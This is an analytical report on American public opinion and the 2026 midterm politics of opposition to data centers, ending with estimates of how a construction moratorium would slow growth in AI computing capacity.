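| Planned vote in the midterms | Data centers for banking, video and photos | Data centers for training AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 41% support, 27% oppose | 29% support, 41% oppose |
| Republican | 54% support, 19% oppose | 46% support, 24% oppose |

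Republican voters still supported AI data centers by 22 points when the question didn't mention building one in their community. Many seem to agree with Trump that the country needs data centers but, like their neighbors, want them built somewhere else. Requiring local consent fits that view much better than a national halt does.

Support for a halt depends on how pollsters describe it. In a June poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, 49 percent supported a moratorium on building new data centers and 16 percent opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Yet only 34 percent of the same respondents opposed a data center near their home, and 38 percent supported one. So at least 15 percent of respondents supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near their home. They probably see a moratorium as a way to slow down and get the rules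 right.

When Morning Consult asked people to choose between two policies, 45 percent wanted the United States to stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, and 38 percent wanted it to keep building them and increase the power supply, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026). Democrats and Republicans both preferred to stop, Democrats by a larger margin. The Republican preference conflicts with Republicans' answers to ITIF, perhaps because Morning Consult's question reminded people of the strain on the grid.

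These results are good for Ocasio-Cortez, but neither question describes her bill. Someone who wants a one-year pause might reject a halt with no end date.

### Why people object

When Gallup asked people in April to explain their position in their own words, half of opponents mentioned resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. The other main reasons were quality of life (22 percent), living costs (20 percent), pollution (16 percent) and negative views of AI (14 percent) (Washington Times, 2026).

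**Water and land.** Water is probably the most widely shared complaint. In the University of Virginia survey, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words that both Democrats and Republicans used to explain their views. Democrats used "environment" more often than Republicans did. Gallup counted people who would rather use the land for something else under quality of life, so its figures do not show how many were thinking of farmland. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reports that many residents of Saline, Michigan, were thinking of farmland.

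Few people mention electricity bills first, but most worry about them when a pollster brings them up. Volcovici and Lange reported that 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. Global Strategy Group gave voters a list of concerns, and 38 percent put higher utility costs in their top three, more than chose any other concern.

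Electricity bills may explain less of the opposition than these numbers suggest. In a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people, those who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than those who expected it to raise them. When Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, that relationship weakened by about half. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). But "quality of life" is a broad term, and some people may have used it to restate whether they wanted the data center. A governor who keeps data centers from raising electricity bills should still expect a lot of opposition.

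Only 16 percent of opponents raised pollution unprompted, but Democratic strategists think the issue could grow. Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* reports that Climate Power has been advising campaigns to talk about pollution. In the group's poll of Latinos, whom Democrats want to win back, 64 percent said keeping costs down and limiting pollution were equally important in meeting data centers' energy demand.

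In the Global Strategy Group poll, voters who distrust AI companies to look out for them when new data centers are built outnumber those who trust them by 27 points. Technology companies and utilities are each distrusted by a net 18 points, while local elected officials are trusted by a net 11. Voters in both parties are also skeptical of the financial deals. In Climate Power's winter survey, 54 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters thought data centers often got large tax breaks without giving the community enough relief in return. Only 14 percent of Harris voters and 18 percent of Trump voters thought data centers brought in massive revenue that lowered residents' taxes.

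People rarely give fear of AI as their main reason for opposing data centers, but experiments suggest that it matters. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomized survey experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own costs and benefits but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). ITIF's comparison of uses fits this conclusion, because a data center for training AI presumably needs land, water and power just as one for online banking does.

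Fear of AI does not easily explain why opposition grew so quickly. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed about the same while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. Opposition was also nearly as high among heavy users of AI (60 percent), who were more optimistic about the technology, as among people who did not use it (64 percent). Perhaps people already distrusted AI, and news of local fights gave them something specific to oppose.

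Republicans and Democrats also disagree more about AI than about water. In the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats called AI bad for society, while 51 percent of Republicans called it good. Forty percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. This partisan gap supports The New Republic's complaint about how Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders framed their moratorium. But in Annenberg's survey, 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

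### Do opponents want the same remedy?

Miklian notes that residents fighting a data center often want "divergent and even contradictory things." Some want to keep it out permanently, some want time to study it, and others want a better deal. A temporary pause satisfies only the people who asked for time. In March 2026, for example, the council in Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers for 180 days but let two projects already seeking permits continue, so the vote did not help residents who wanted to stop those two.

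Nationally, almost every restriction is popular. Global Strategy Group found 76 percent support for making data centers pay the full cost of the energy and grid infrastructure they need, and 73 percent for stronger protections from air, water and noise pollution. The ITIF poll also found overwhelming support for making them pay in full and for giving residents a binding vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). A temporary pause, an end to state tax breaks and minimum distances from homes and schools all had strong support. Support exceeded opposition by 20 points even for a permanent statewide ban.

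Shapiro, Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez can therefore each cite a poll that supports their approach. The poll questions let people support all of these policies at once, even though the policies can conflict. Pollsters would have to make opponents of data centers choose among the policies to learn which one they prefer, and would ideally describe the drawbacks of each.

The best evidence is limited. *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, that compared several approaches. The most appealing was to build data centers while protecting consumers from high costs and environmental harm. That result favors the governors, but the poll predates most of the backlash.

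Money would win over some opponents. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what size of one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. A $10,000 rebate for each of Archbald's 7,500 residents would cost $75 million, less than the $101 million agreement that nearby Olyphant accepted. People may demand a different amount when a company makes a real offer. Those who would refuse any plausible rebate could still fill a council meeting.

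Agreement about data centers also does not make voters trust Democrats to deal with them. In an April poll, 46 percent trusted neither party on the issue or did not know which to trust, and Democrats led Republicans by only two points among the whole sample.

### How clean power could split the coalition

Climate Power's polling suggests that using clean energy to power data centers could win over many opponents. In the April survey, voters opposed a local data center by 9 points, but they supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. Support was highest for new wind and solar power. Voters opposed a data center with diesel or gas generators next door by 18 points.

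The people who switched to supporting data centers when the power was clean came mostly from Democratic-leaning groups, such as Democratic women, liberal Democrats, college-educated women and people of color. Men under 55 and non-conservative Republicans tended to support data centers whatever the power source. In rural counties with contested data centers, a majority supported a clean-powered one, but support was lower than among voters overall.

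A developer that offered solar and wind power might therefore satisfy many urban liberals and leave the most determined rural opponents to fight without them. That would suit people who mainly object to pollution, but it would break up the alliance Cohen describes.

Climate Power promotes clean energy, so it has an interest in this result. The 40-point swing is also probably larger than a real developer could achieve, because Climate Power asked people to assume that the clean power would arrive, and opponents who distrust technology companies might not believe that promise. Still, Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports a similar swing in the group's larger winter survey, where voters supported clean-powered data centers by 25 points.

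In August, Climate Power sent Democrats a memo with three principles meant to hold the coalition together: companies should pay their own way, use clean energy and give communities a "real say." Axios pointed out that politicians in both parties, and the White House, already say companies should pay. That demand unites voters but does little to distinguish Democrats from Republicans. Clean energy distinguishes them more clearly, but rural and urban opponents of data centers may disagree about it.

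A 1,000 MW data center campus running at full load would need about 4,000 MW of solar panels to match its annual electricity use, if the panels produced a quarter of their maximum output on average. At six acres per megawatt, they would cover about 24,000 acres, or 37 square miles. ITIF found that Americans supported a solar farm in their community by 47 percent to 22. But a farmer who objected to losing 500 acres to a data center would have little reason to prefer a solar-powered one that took about 50 times as much land.

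## Did opposition to data centers win votes in 2026?

When voters decided directly on data centers in 2026, they nearly always chose to limit them, including in Republican areas. Democrats who had criticized data centers also won major races in Texas, Ohio and Michigan. But Democrats won almost everywhere on November 3, and some of them beat Republicans who had promised to pause construction. The issue probably won Democrats some votes, but the results don't show that it decided any major race.

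### Ads and winning candidates

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, ABC News reported, using figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. If the two parties paid for all of these ads, Democrats spent at least $285 million. The spending shows that Democratic strategists expected the issue to win votes, but it is weaker evidence that the issue did. Many of the ads may have been mostly about electricity bills.

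Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the winners in the 34 governors' races the Associated Press had called by November 6 supported stronger data center regulation or restrictions, including 12 who supported bans or moratoriums. The progressive outlet More Perfect Union counted only six winning governors who supported moratoriums, according to *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). The two groups may have disagreed about whether to count candidates who wanted a partial or conditional pause.

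The winners who want a pause include Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, who agrees with Senator Raphael Warnock's call for a statewide moratorium.

These counts leave out the losing candidates. By the fall, many Republicans also wanted stronger regulation. If most losing candidates did, the figure of 32 out of 34 is weak evidence about why the winners won.

### Local ballot measures

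Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3 and favored limits in 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia's count in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them.

| What voters did on November 3 | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
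| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval, financial guarantees or advisory statements against data centers | 7 |
| Defeated changes that would have opened land to data centers | 5 |
| Defeated advisory statements in favor of data centers | 7 |
| Defeated a village's negotiating terms with a developer | 1 |
| Defeated a review requirement for industrial projects | 1 |

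The last row, from Harwood, North Dakota, is the exception. The proposed review there would have applied to other industrial developments as well as data centers, so some people may have voted against more red tape in general.

Slade and colleagues give a different total, reporting that 44 of 47 measures passed. Their 47 probably combines the 41 measures in November with six decided earlier in the year. Ballotpedia found that voters favored limits in all six earlier votes, which would mean they favored limits in 46 of the 47. The figure of 44 cannot be the number that passed, because voters defeated 14 measures in November alone. It may come from an incomplete count, since Slade and colleagues also wrote that all but one measure had passed and that officials were still counting eight. Ballotpedia's figure is more reliable because it accounts for every measure.

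**Republican areas.** Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that limits won about 70 percent of the vote or more in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reported that 77 percent of voters in Edgewater, Florida, approved a ban. All six places are in counties that Trump carried in 2024.

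A limit needs many Republican votes to win by that much in a Republican town. Suppose 70 percent of a town's voters are Republicans and 70 percent of voters support the limit. Even if everyone else voted for it, at least 40 of every 70 Republicans must have done so too. This supports Cohen's claim that opposition to data centers crosses party lines, and it is better evidence than a poll because the vote had consequences.

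The result was similar in a more liberal area. In June, more than 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, approved the nation's first permanent ban on data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*.

But these places were not a random sample of the country. Many measures were on the ballot because residents were already fighting a project or worried that one was coming. The electorates were also small. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, and 77 percent of all the votes were for restrictions.

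Many of the Ohio bans apply only to data centers that use more than 25 MW, so smaller ones could still open. Two other measures give residents a vote on individual projects. Grove City, Ohio, will require voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require it for any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Under rules like these, the Olyphant council would have needed voter approval for the settlement it made with a developer against residents' wishes.

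A Republican can vote against data centers on a ballot measure and still vote for every Republican candidate. A measure limiting data centers can therefore win 70 percent of the vote in a town without gaining Democratic candidates any votes there.

### Five statewide races

In five large races where data centers were an issue, the Democrat won, whichever candidate had the stricter position.

| Race | Democrat's position by the fall | Republican's position by the fall |
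|---|---|---|
| Governor of Texas | Gina Hinojosa: moratorium until the legislature could act | Greg Abbott: no new grid connections during a state audit |
| Governor of Ohio | Amy Acton: "conditional moratorium" | Vivek Ramaswamy: data centers should offset their electricity use |
| Governor of Pennsylvania | Josh Shapiro: conditions on permits and tax breaks | Stacy Garrity: temporary moratorium |
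| Senator from Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed: conditions, plus support for a local moratorium | Mike Rogers: one-year moratorium |
| Governor of Wisconsin | David Crowley: moratorium, after first opposing one | Tom Tiffany: no tax incentives |

**Texas** is the best test of whether the issue can win over rural Republicans. Counties there have no zoning power, so they can't block a project the way Archbald's council did, and state elections are one of the few ways residents can object. Hinojosa, a state representative from Austin, took the issue to the Panhandle, where developers are building enormous data centers. She told a crowd in Amarillo that data centers belong to "the richest men in the world" and that "we're all footing the bill" (Levy, 2026, *‘There are no rules. It is the wild west of data centers’*). In a post, she also accused Abbott of selling out rural Republicans by taking $20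 million from data center interests (Hinojosa, 2026).

Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, but by August 2026 he had paused new data center connections to the grid. He still lost to Hinojosa, who had 56 percent of the vote on election night, according to *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026). Abbott had won by more than 10 points in 2022 and led by 6 or 7 in polls over the summer.

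Rural Texas moved toward the Democrats. The Texas Tribune compared James Talarico's winning Senate campaign with Beto O'Rourke's losing one in 2018, in an analysis reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror as *Republicans lost ground in rural Texas, adding to historic wipeout* (2026). It found that Talarico narrowed the Republican lead in rural counties by about 10 points and did about 15 points better than O'Rourke in exurban counties. In Lubbock County, where two Republicans founded a protest group against data centers, Talarico won nearly 41 percent of the vote, compared with O'Rourke's 35.

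But these voters could not have elected Hinojosa on their own. Rural counties cast about 8 percent of the state's vote. If they moved 10 points toward her, as they did toward Talarico, they added about 0.8 points to a statewide margin of at least 12. *Data center backlash cracks rural Texas Republican wall* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026), published before the election, uses a broader count in which rural voters make up just under a fifth of the electorate. By that count, the same shift would have added less than 2 points.

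Rural counties may also have moved less than the state as a whole. O'Rourke lost the 2018 Senate race by about 3 points. If Talarico's margin was close to Hinojosa's, Texas moved about 15 points toward the Democrats between the two Senate races. The gain in Lubbock County was remarkable for Lubbock but probably no larger than the statewide gain. If data centers had caused a distinctly rural revolt, rural counties should have moved more than the state, though a comparison with 2022 or 2024 might show more movement in rural areas.

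The largest shifts were elsewhere. In Hidalgo County on the Mexican border, where about 90 percent of residents are Latino, Trump won 51 percent in 2024 and Hinojosa won 71 percent in 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa’s Win Was the Most Important of the Entire Midterms*). Border counties also had the largest increase in turnout of any region (DeGuzman, Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Texas border counties swing from Trump to Democrats*). These changes would be hard to explain mainly by data centers.

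Some rural Republicans helped Hinojosa by not voting. About 90 percent of the counties where turnout fell were rural. Hallie Bertrand, who helped found the Lubbock group, had told Levy that some Republicans might switch sides "or scoot a little closer to the middle." Sid Miller, the outgoing Republican agriculture commissioner, said after the election that rural Texans "felt betrayed." He mainly blamed Abbott's private school vouchers but also mentioned data centers, transmission lines and a ban on THC products.

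Even the anger at development went beyond data centers. Joie Miller, a Republican who turned against her party, lives in Grimes County near a huge chip factory that Elon Musk is building. Opposition to data centers may partly reflect a larger complaint that the state lets rich companies do what they like with rural land.

The strongest evidence that the issue hurt a Republican comes from Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger, ran an ad calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers in Ohio." In an August memo, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee wrote that data centers, more than anything else, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," according to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026). The committee had access to private polling and no reason to flatter Brown, but it did have a reason to exaggerate the problem if it wanted Husted to change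 his position.

Husted lost despite his own bill to make technology companies pay for their power infrastructure. Perhaps voters didn't know about the bill, or thought it too little after his earlier support for data centers.

In the governor's race, Acton toughened her position. In June, she wanted data centers to supply their own power, and by August she wanted a conditional moratorium. Ramaswamy had supported data centers before he too expressed concern about their electricity use. The issue probably helped Acton, since 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Brown and Acton both won, but the results don't show how many votes the issue won them.

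In **Pennsylvania**, the candidate with the tougher position on data centers lost. Garrity said in January that the state should welcome more of them, but by August she wanted a pause and was running ads against Shapiro for allowing "data centers in our backyards." Shapiro, who won, had recruited Amazon the year before and never endorsed a halt. His August executive order may have helped by giving worried voters something, and he also had other accomplishments as governor to run on.

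Democrats also took the state Senate from Republicans, so Shapiro may now be able to write his conditions into law before 2028.

**Michigan** was similar. Rogers had supported data centers before calling for a one-year moratorium in August. El-Sayed told the Washington Post in the spring that he did not want to "inadvertently exit the playing field" by demanding a halt. He later opposed new approvals until there were federal guardrails. By late August, Elliott reported, he was asking that data centers cover their power costs, use less water and give communities a "meaningful say." At the end of the campaign he visited Ypsilanti Township, where residents were fighting a data center, and said he supported a local moratorium.

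Rogers therefore had the simpler and stricter statewide promise, but he lost. Michigan voters may have found El-Sayed more believable because he had been skeptical of the industry for longer, or they may just have wanted a Democrat.

In **Wisconsin's** Democratic primary for governor, Francesca Hong pledged to "stop AI data centers." Crowley opposed a moratorium and said that "all data centers are not all created equal." Crowley won the nomination in August, so even Democratic primary voters did not insist on a halt.

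Tiffany then attacked Crowley from the other side, calling him "Data Center David Crowley." Crowley changed his mind and supported a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Two days after winning, he told the Associated Press that he was considering disclosure rules, a community support requirement and ratepayer protections. Shapiro and Newsom have adopted conditions like these, and Crowley may find them easier to pass than a moratorium.

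### Did the issue cause the Democratic wins?

The main reason to doubt that opposition to data centers won votes is that Democrats also won where data centers were a minor issue. By November 6 they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). Bonatesta reported that they had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats and increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had not gained ground in any. With gains that large, many Democratic critics of data centers would have won whatever they said about the issue.

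The Associated Press reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Ruddock, whose article celebrates the ballot results, also notes that one issue rarely decides a large campaign. She lists the cost of groceries and gas, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration agents as other concerns.

An issue can still matter without being any voter's top concern. Many Democrats cited data centers as one reason life costs too much, so a voter who told a pollster "affordability" may have been thinking partly of an electricity bill. An issue that moved 1 percent of voters could also decide a close race. That argument is reasonable for a close House district, and Aronoff makes it about a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District, but it is much less convincing for Hinojosa, who won by at least 12 points.

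Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium, 17 of whom flipped a Republican seat. They take this as proof that politicians must regulate data centers "or lose hard." But they don't report how many moratorium supporters lost, or how Democrats with weaker positions did in similar districts. Without those figures, readers can't rule out that the national wave explains all 17 flipped seats.

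Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, reads the election as a defeat for data centers at every level of government. That is right about the policies the winners promised, but it doesn't show that voters chose the winners because of those promises.

Clayton Tucker, a rancher who became the first Democrat since 1986 to win election as Texas agriculture commissioner, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory. He would know what ranchers asked him about, which was mostly water. But candidates usually explain their wins in ways that flatter them, and other Democrats won statewide in Texas in the same election.

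Elections to Georgia's Public Service Commission are better evidence because the commission regulates utilities, which makes them a fairly direct test of anger about electricity. Democrats won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centers on bills was a major issue. In 2026 they kept those seats and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. The 2025 wins are more informative because they came before the midterm wave. Still, voters angry about their bills may not have blamed data centers, and some people probably just voted for their party.

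Industry spending didn't prevent any of this. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is part of a network that spent millions on races around the country. Ruddock reports that the network's spending achieved little. This suggests that a hopeful can survive the industry's opposition, at least in a good year for Democrats.

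### How to measure the effect

Researchers could compare counties where companies had proposed data centers with similar counties without such proposals. If Democrats had gained 12 points since 2022 in the first group and 10 in the second, the national wave would account for most of the gain and data centers for perhaps 2 points. The counties would need to match in income, education, ethnicity and past voting, because developers don't choose sites at random.

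Television ads would allow another test. Neighboring counties in the same state often see different ads because they belong to different TV markets. If Democrats did better in counties where more ads mentioned data centers than in the counties next door, the ads probably helped. Researchers would have to account for the other ads in each market, since campaigns that spend heavily on one message tend to spend heavily on others.

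Ohio's ballot measures could show how many opponents of data centers stayed loyal to Republicans. If a ban got 75 percent in a precinct and Brown got 45 percent, at least 30 percent of voters there backed the ban but not Brown. Where officials release anonymous records of individual ballots, researchers could count these voters directly. To find out whether the issue won Brown new votes, they would also have to compare the precinct's results with those from earlier elections.

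Surveys that interview the same people before and after the campaign could show which Republicans voted for the Democrat and which stayed home. A Republican who voted for Hinojosa because of data centers might consider another Democrat in 2028, while one who skipped the election to punish Abbott may come back for a different Republican.

To settle the argument among the hopefuls, researchers would also have to compare Democrats who promised a moratorium with Democrats who promised conditions on data centers, after adjusting for how their districts normally vote. Chris Gibbs, who chairs the Ohio Democratic Party's rural caucus, said in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that some people think a party of "no data centers" could "run the table." He disagreed, and wanted Democrats to help towns get better deals instead. Ohio's general election results don't prove him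 wrong, because voters there never chose between two Democrats who disagreed on the question.

### Could Republicans claim the issue by 2028?

Republicans have good reason to seek votes by opposing data centers. About 75 percent of data centers under construction and 80 percent of those planned are in mostly Republican states, according to Cleanview research reported in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Many of the people who will live near them are therefore Republican voters.

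Several Republicans changed position quickly. Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, mocked opponents of data centers and said "there ain't no bans coming." A few weeks later he spent more than $2 million on one primary ad promising to protect the state from data centers, and he won the nomination. Ken Paxton, who lost to Talarico in Texas, proposed blocking data centers that might use Chinese technology. Opposing data centers over China and children's safety could suit Republicans better than opposing them over corporate power.

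In August, Trump said communities that refuse a data center are "making a mistake." Elliott argues that Republicans will struggle to convince voters they would really resist construction while Trump is promoting it. Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has looked for a position of his own, and blames Trump for keeping Republicans from using an easy issue.

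Rogers, Garrity, Abbott and Paxton, all Republicans, took tougher positions in August and lost in November. Voters may have found them insincere, but Crowley, a Democrat, changed his position even later and won. Because the year was so good for Democrats, the results can't show whether changing position late helps a Republican.

The next Republican nominee will have more freedom on data centers because Trump will be leaving office. Vice President JD Vance would have less than most, because opponents could hold him responsible for the administration's support for them. He has also had a clear warning of the opposition, since about half of November's ballot measures on data centers were in Ohio, his home state.

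Vance could still say that companies should pay for their own power and that towns should be free to refuse data centers. Trump has accepted that companies should pay, and Republican voters tend to want data centers built outside their own neighborhoods. This position would be close to what Kelly and Beshear propose, and it could take away much of the Democrats' advantage. Husted's defeat suggests that promising to make companies pay may not be enough by itself.

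A Republican outside the administration could go further. Josh Hawley already wants a national moratorium, and Ron DeSantis sided with local opponents early in 2026. If either ran against Vance, Republican primary voters would have a choice on the issue. If Hawley then won the nomination, a Democrat who favored conditions would have the weaker position on data centers, as Shapiro did against Garrity.

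Democrats also have more to defend than they did before the midterms, because Hinojosa, Acton, Bottoms and Crowley will have to make decisions about real projects that affect construction unions and county budgets. Slade and colleagues cite an estimate that the new governors who support moratoriums could affect 41 percent of the data centers awaiting construction. Republicans could easily run ads against a governor who promised a pause and then approved a large campus.

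The Democratic nominee could have a similar problem in 2028. Shapiro celebrated Amazon's investment, and Whitmer attended OpenAI's groundbreaking in Saline Township. If either is nominated, a Republican who opposes data centers could use that against them, much as Tiffany tried to do with Crowley.

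## What would a construction pause do to AI development?

A pause on building data centers would slow AI, but probably by only months unless it lasted several years. If it exempted projects already under way, it would have little effect before 2029. Ocasio-Cortez's bill would stop those projects too, so it could set American computing capacity back by about as long as the pause lasted.

The case for governing AI through its buildings goes like this:

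1. Companies need more and more computing power (compute) to train and run the most capable AI models.
2. Compute needs large buildings and a lot of electricity.
3. Governments can see those buildings and withhold permits for them.
4. Halting construction therefore slows AI and gives lawmakers time.
5. Companies that want to build again have a reason to accept regulation.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports that Sanders targeted data centers to slow AI while Congress debates guardrails. Some of his opponents agree that a pause would slow AI. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier write that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." They object that the bill would put politicians in charge of rationing progress, and they deny that it would buy time for safety.

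### How much of AI's growth needs new buildings

Training with more compute has consistently produced better models. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the industry's growth.

By January 2026 the world's AI chips also needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Data centers on this scale are hard to hide. Epoch AI can list dozens of them by name, owner and expected capacity, even though it has no authority to inspect them.

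Compute could still grow during a construction pause, because companies can install better chips in the buildings they already have. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over roughly the same period, the performance each dollar bought rose 49 percent a year, after inflation. Companies must therefore also have raised their spending on chips by about 68 percent a year (1.49 × 1.68 ≈ 2.5). By this split, better chips account for a little under half of the growth.

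In an existing building, though, the limit is usually electricity, not money. Epoch AI found that from 2019 to 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, so performance per watt grew about 26 percent a year. If companies could add compute only by replacing old chips, their compute would grow at roughly that rate, much more slowly than it does now.

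They would also get a one-time gain from replacing their oldest or least efficient chips. When Epoch AI compiled its figures, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,100 MW of power and the compute of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the compute of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI describes the largest sites as approaching 1,000 MW. Refitting New Carlisle with chips like those in Colossus 2 might therefore double its compute.

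The gain could be larger for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Compute measures only calculations, but running agents also depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips.

A halt would freeze most American compute if the Moratorium Act's ban on "upgrading" covers installing new chips in old racks. Otherwise, companies could partly get around the halt from the first day.

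### What a one-year halt would delay

A halt through 2027 that covered only new sites would have almost no effect on compute until 2029. Epoch AI estimates that companies take about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt-scale data center, so a site they would have started in 2027 would have opened in 2029 or early 2030.

The sites already under way are enormous. The table uses Epoch AI's June 2026 estimates for each site, with compute in millions of H100 equivalents. All later figures are projections.

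| Site | Expected by the end of 2026 | Planned capacity | Date planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 3.7 | January 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 0.99 | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| Google's Goodnight, Texas | 0.25 | 2.0 | October 2027 |
| Amazon's New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.82 | 1.7 | March 2028 |
| Microsoft's Abilene expansion, Texas | 0 | 1.5 | November 2027 |
| Google's Fort Wayne, Indiana | 0.18 | 1.4 | April 2028 |
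| **Total** | **2.2** | **13.8** | |

The world's AI chips had the computing power of just over 15 million H100s in January 2026. These six sites would have nearly as much, and a halt on new sites would not delay any of it.

If the Moratorium Act stopped work on the six sites for exactly a year, about 11.6 million H100 equivalents would arrive in late 2028 and early 2029, a year behind schedule. The delay could be longer, because construction crews would find other jobs. It could be shorter if companies spent the year stockpiling chips and lining up power, then installed the chips all at once.

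The growth rate sets a rough ceiling on the global effect of a pause. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, each year's additions make up about 60 percent of the compute in place at year's end. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the United States lost a full year's additions and no other country took them, the world would end the year with about 43 percent less compute than it otherwise would. Making up the difference would take about seven months at the usual pace.

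A seven-month delay in AI progress would be noticeable but not dramatic. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index, and the top score has been rising 14 points a year. If capabilities followed compute, the delay would leave the top score about 8 points lower than it would otherwise be. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points.

The most advanced research would probably slow less than this, because companies could move computers from serving customers to training models. Customers would notice, since demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition warned that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services," as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and that seems right. But companies need those customers'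 money, so they could not divert all their computers to research.

Existing data centers are also large enough to train very powerful models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the run in about ten days. In 100 days it could train a model with ten times as much compute, and a construction pause would not prevent this.

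A construction pause could also come too late for anyone who expects danger soon. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Globaia's summary. A halt on new sites that began in 2027 would have no effect in those 12 months. It would matter more if dangerous models were still years away.

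A long halt would reduce American compute much more than a one-year pause. If compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, two years without new capacity would leave it at about a sixth of what it would have been. The Moratorium Act has no end date, so if Congress deadlocked, a modest delay could become a very large one without a vote.

### Would companies build abroad?

American companies already use or plan large data centers overseas. OpenAI is due to use a campus in the United Arab Emirates with 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, and Microsoft is due to use one in Sines, Portugal, with 470,000 by September 2027. Epoch AI also lists large sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. Together, the four sites would have about 3 million, less than Hyperion alone. Other countries could therefore replace only part of what the United States stopped building, at least at first.

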